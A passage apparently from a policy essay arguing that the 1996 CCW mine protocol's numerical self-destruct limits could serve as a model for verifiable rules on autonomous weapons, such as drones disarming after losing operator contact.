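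The CCW's weaker mine rules of 1996 may be the more useful model because they set numerical limits that engineers can design to and other countries can test captured mines against. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves, and no more than 10 per cent may fail to do so within 30 days. A back-up must disable most of the rest, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

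Negotiators could set similar figures for autonomous weapons, such as a requirement that no more than one drone in 1,000 stay armed for more than 30 minutes after losing contact with its operator. States could dispute the number, and a state could still change the software in wartime. But its enemy could test captured drones rather than rely on the state's account of how they behave.
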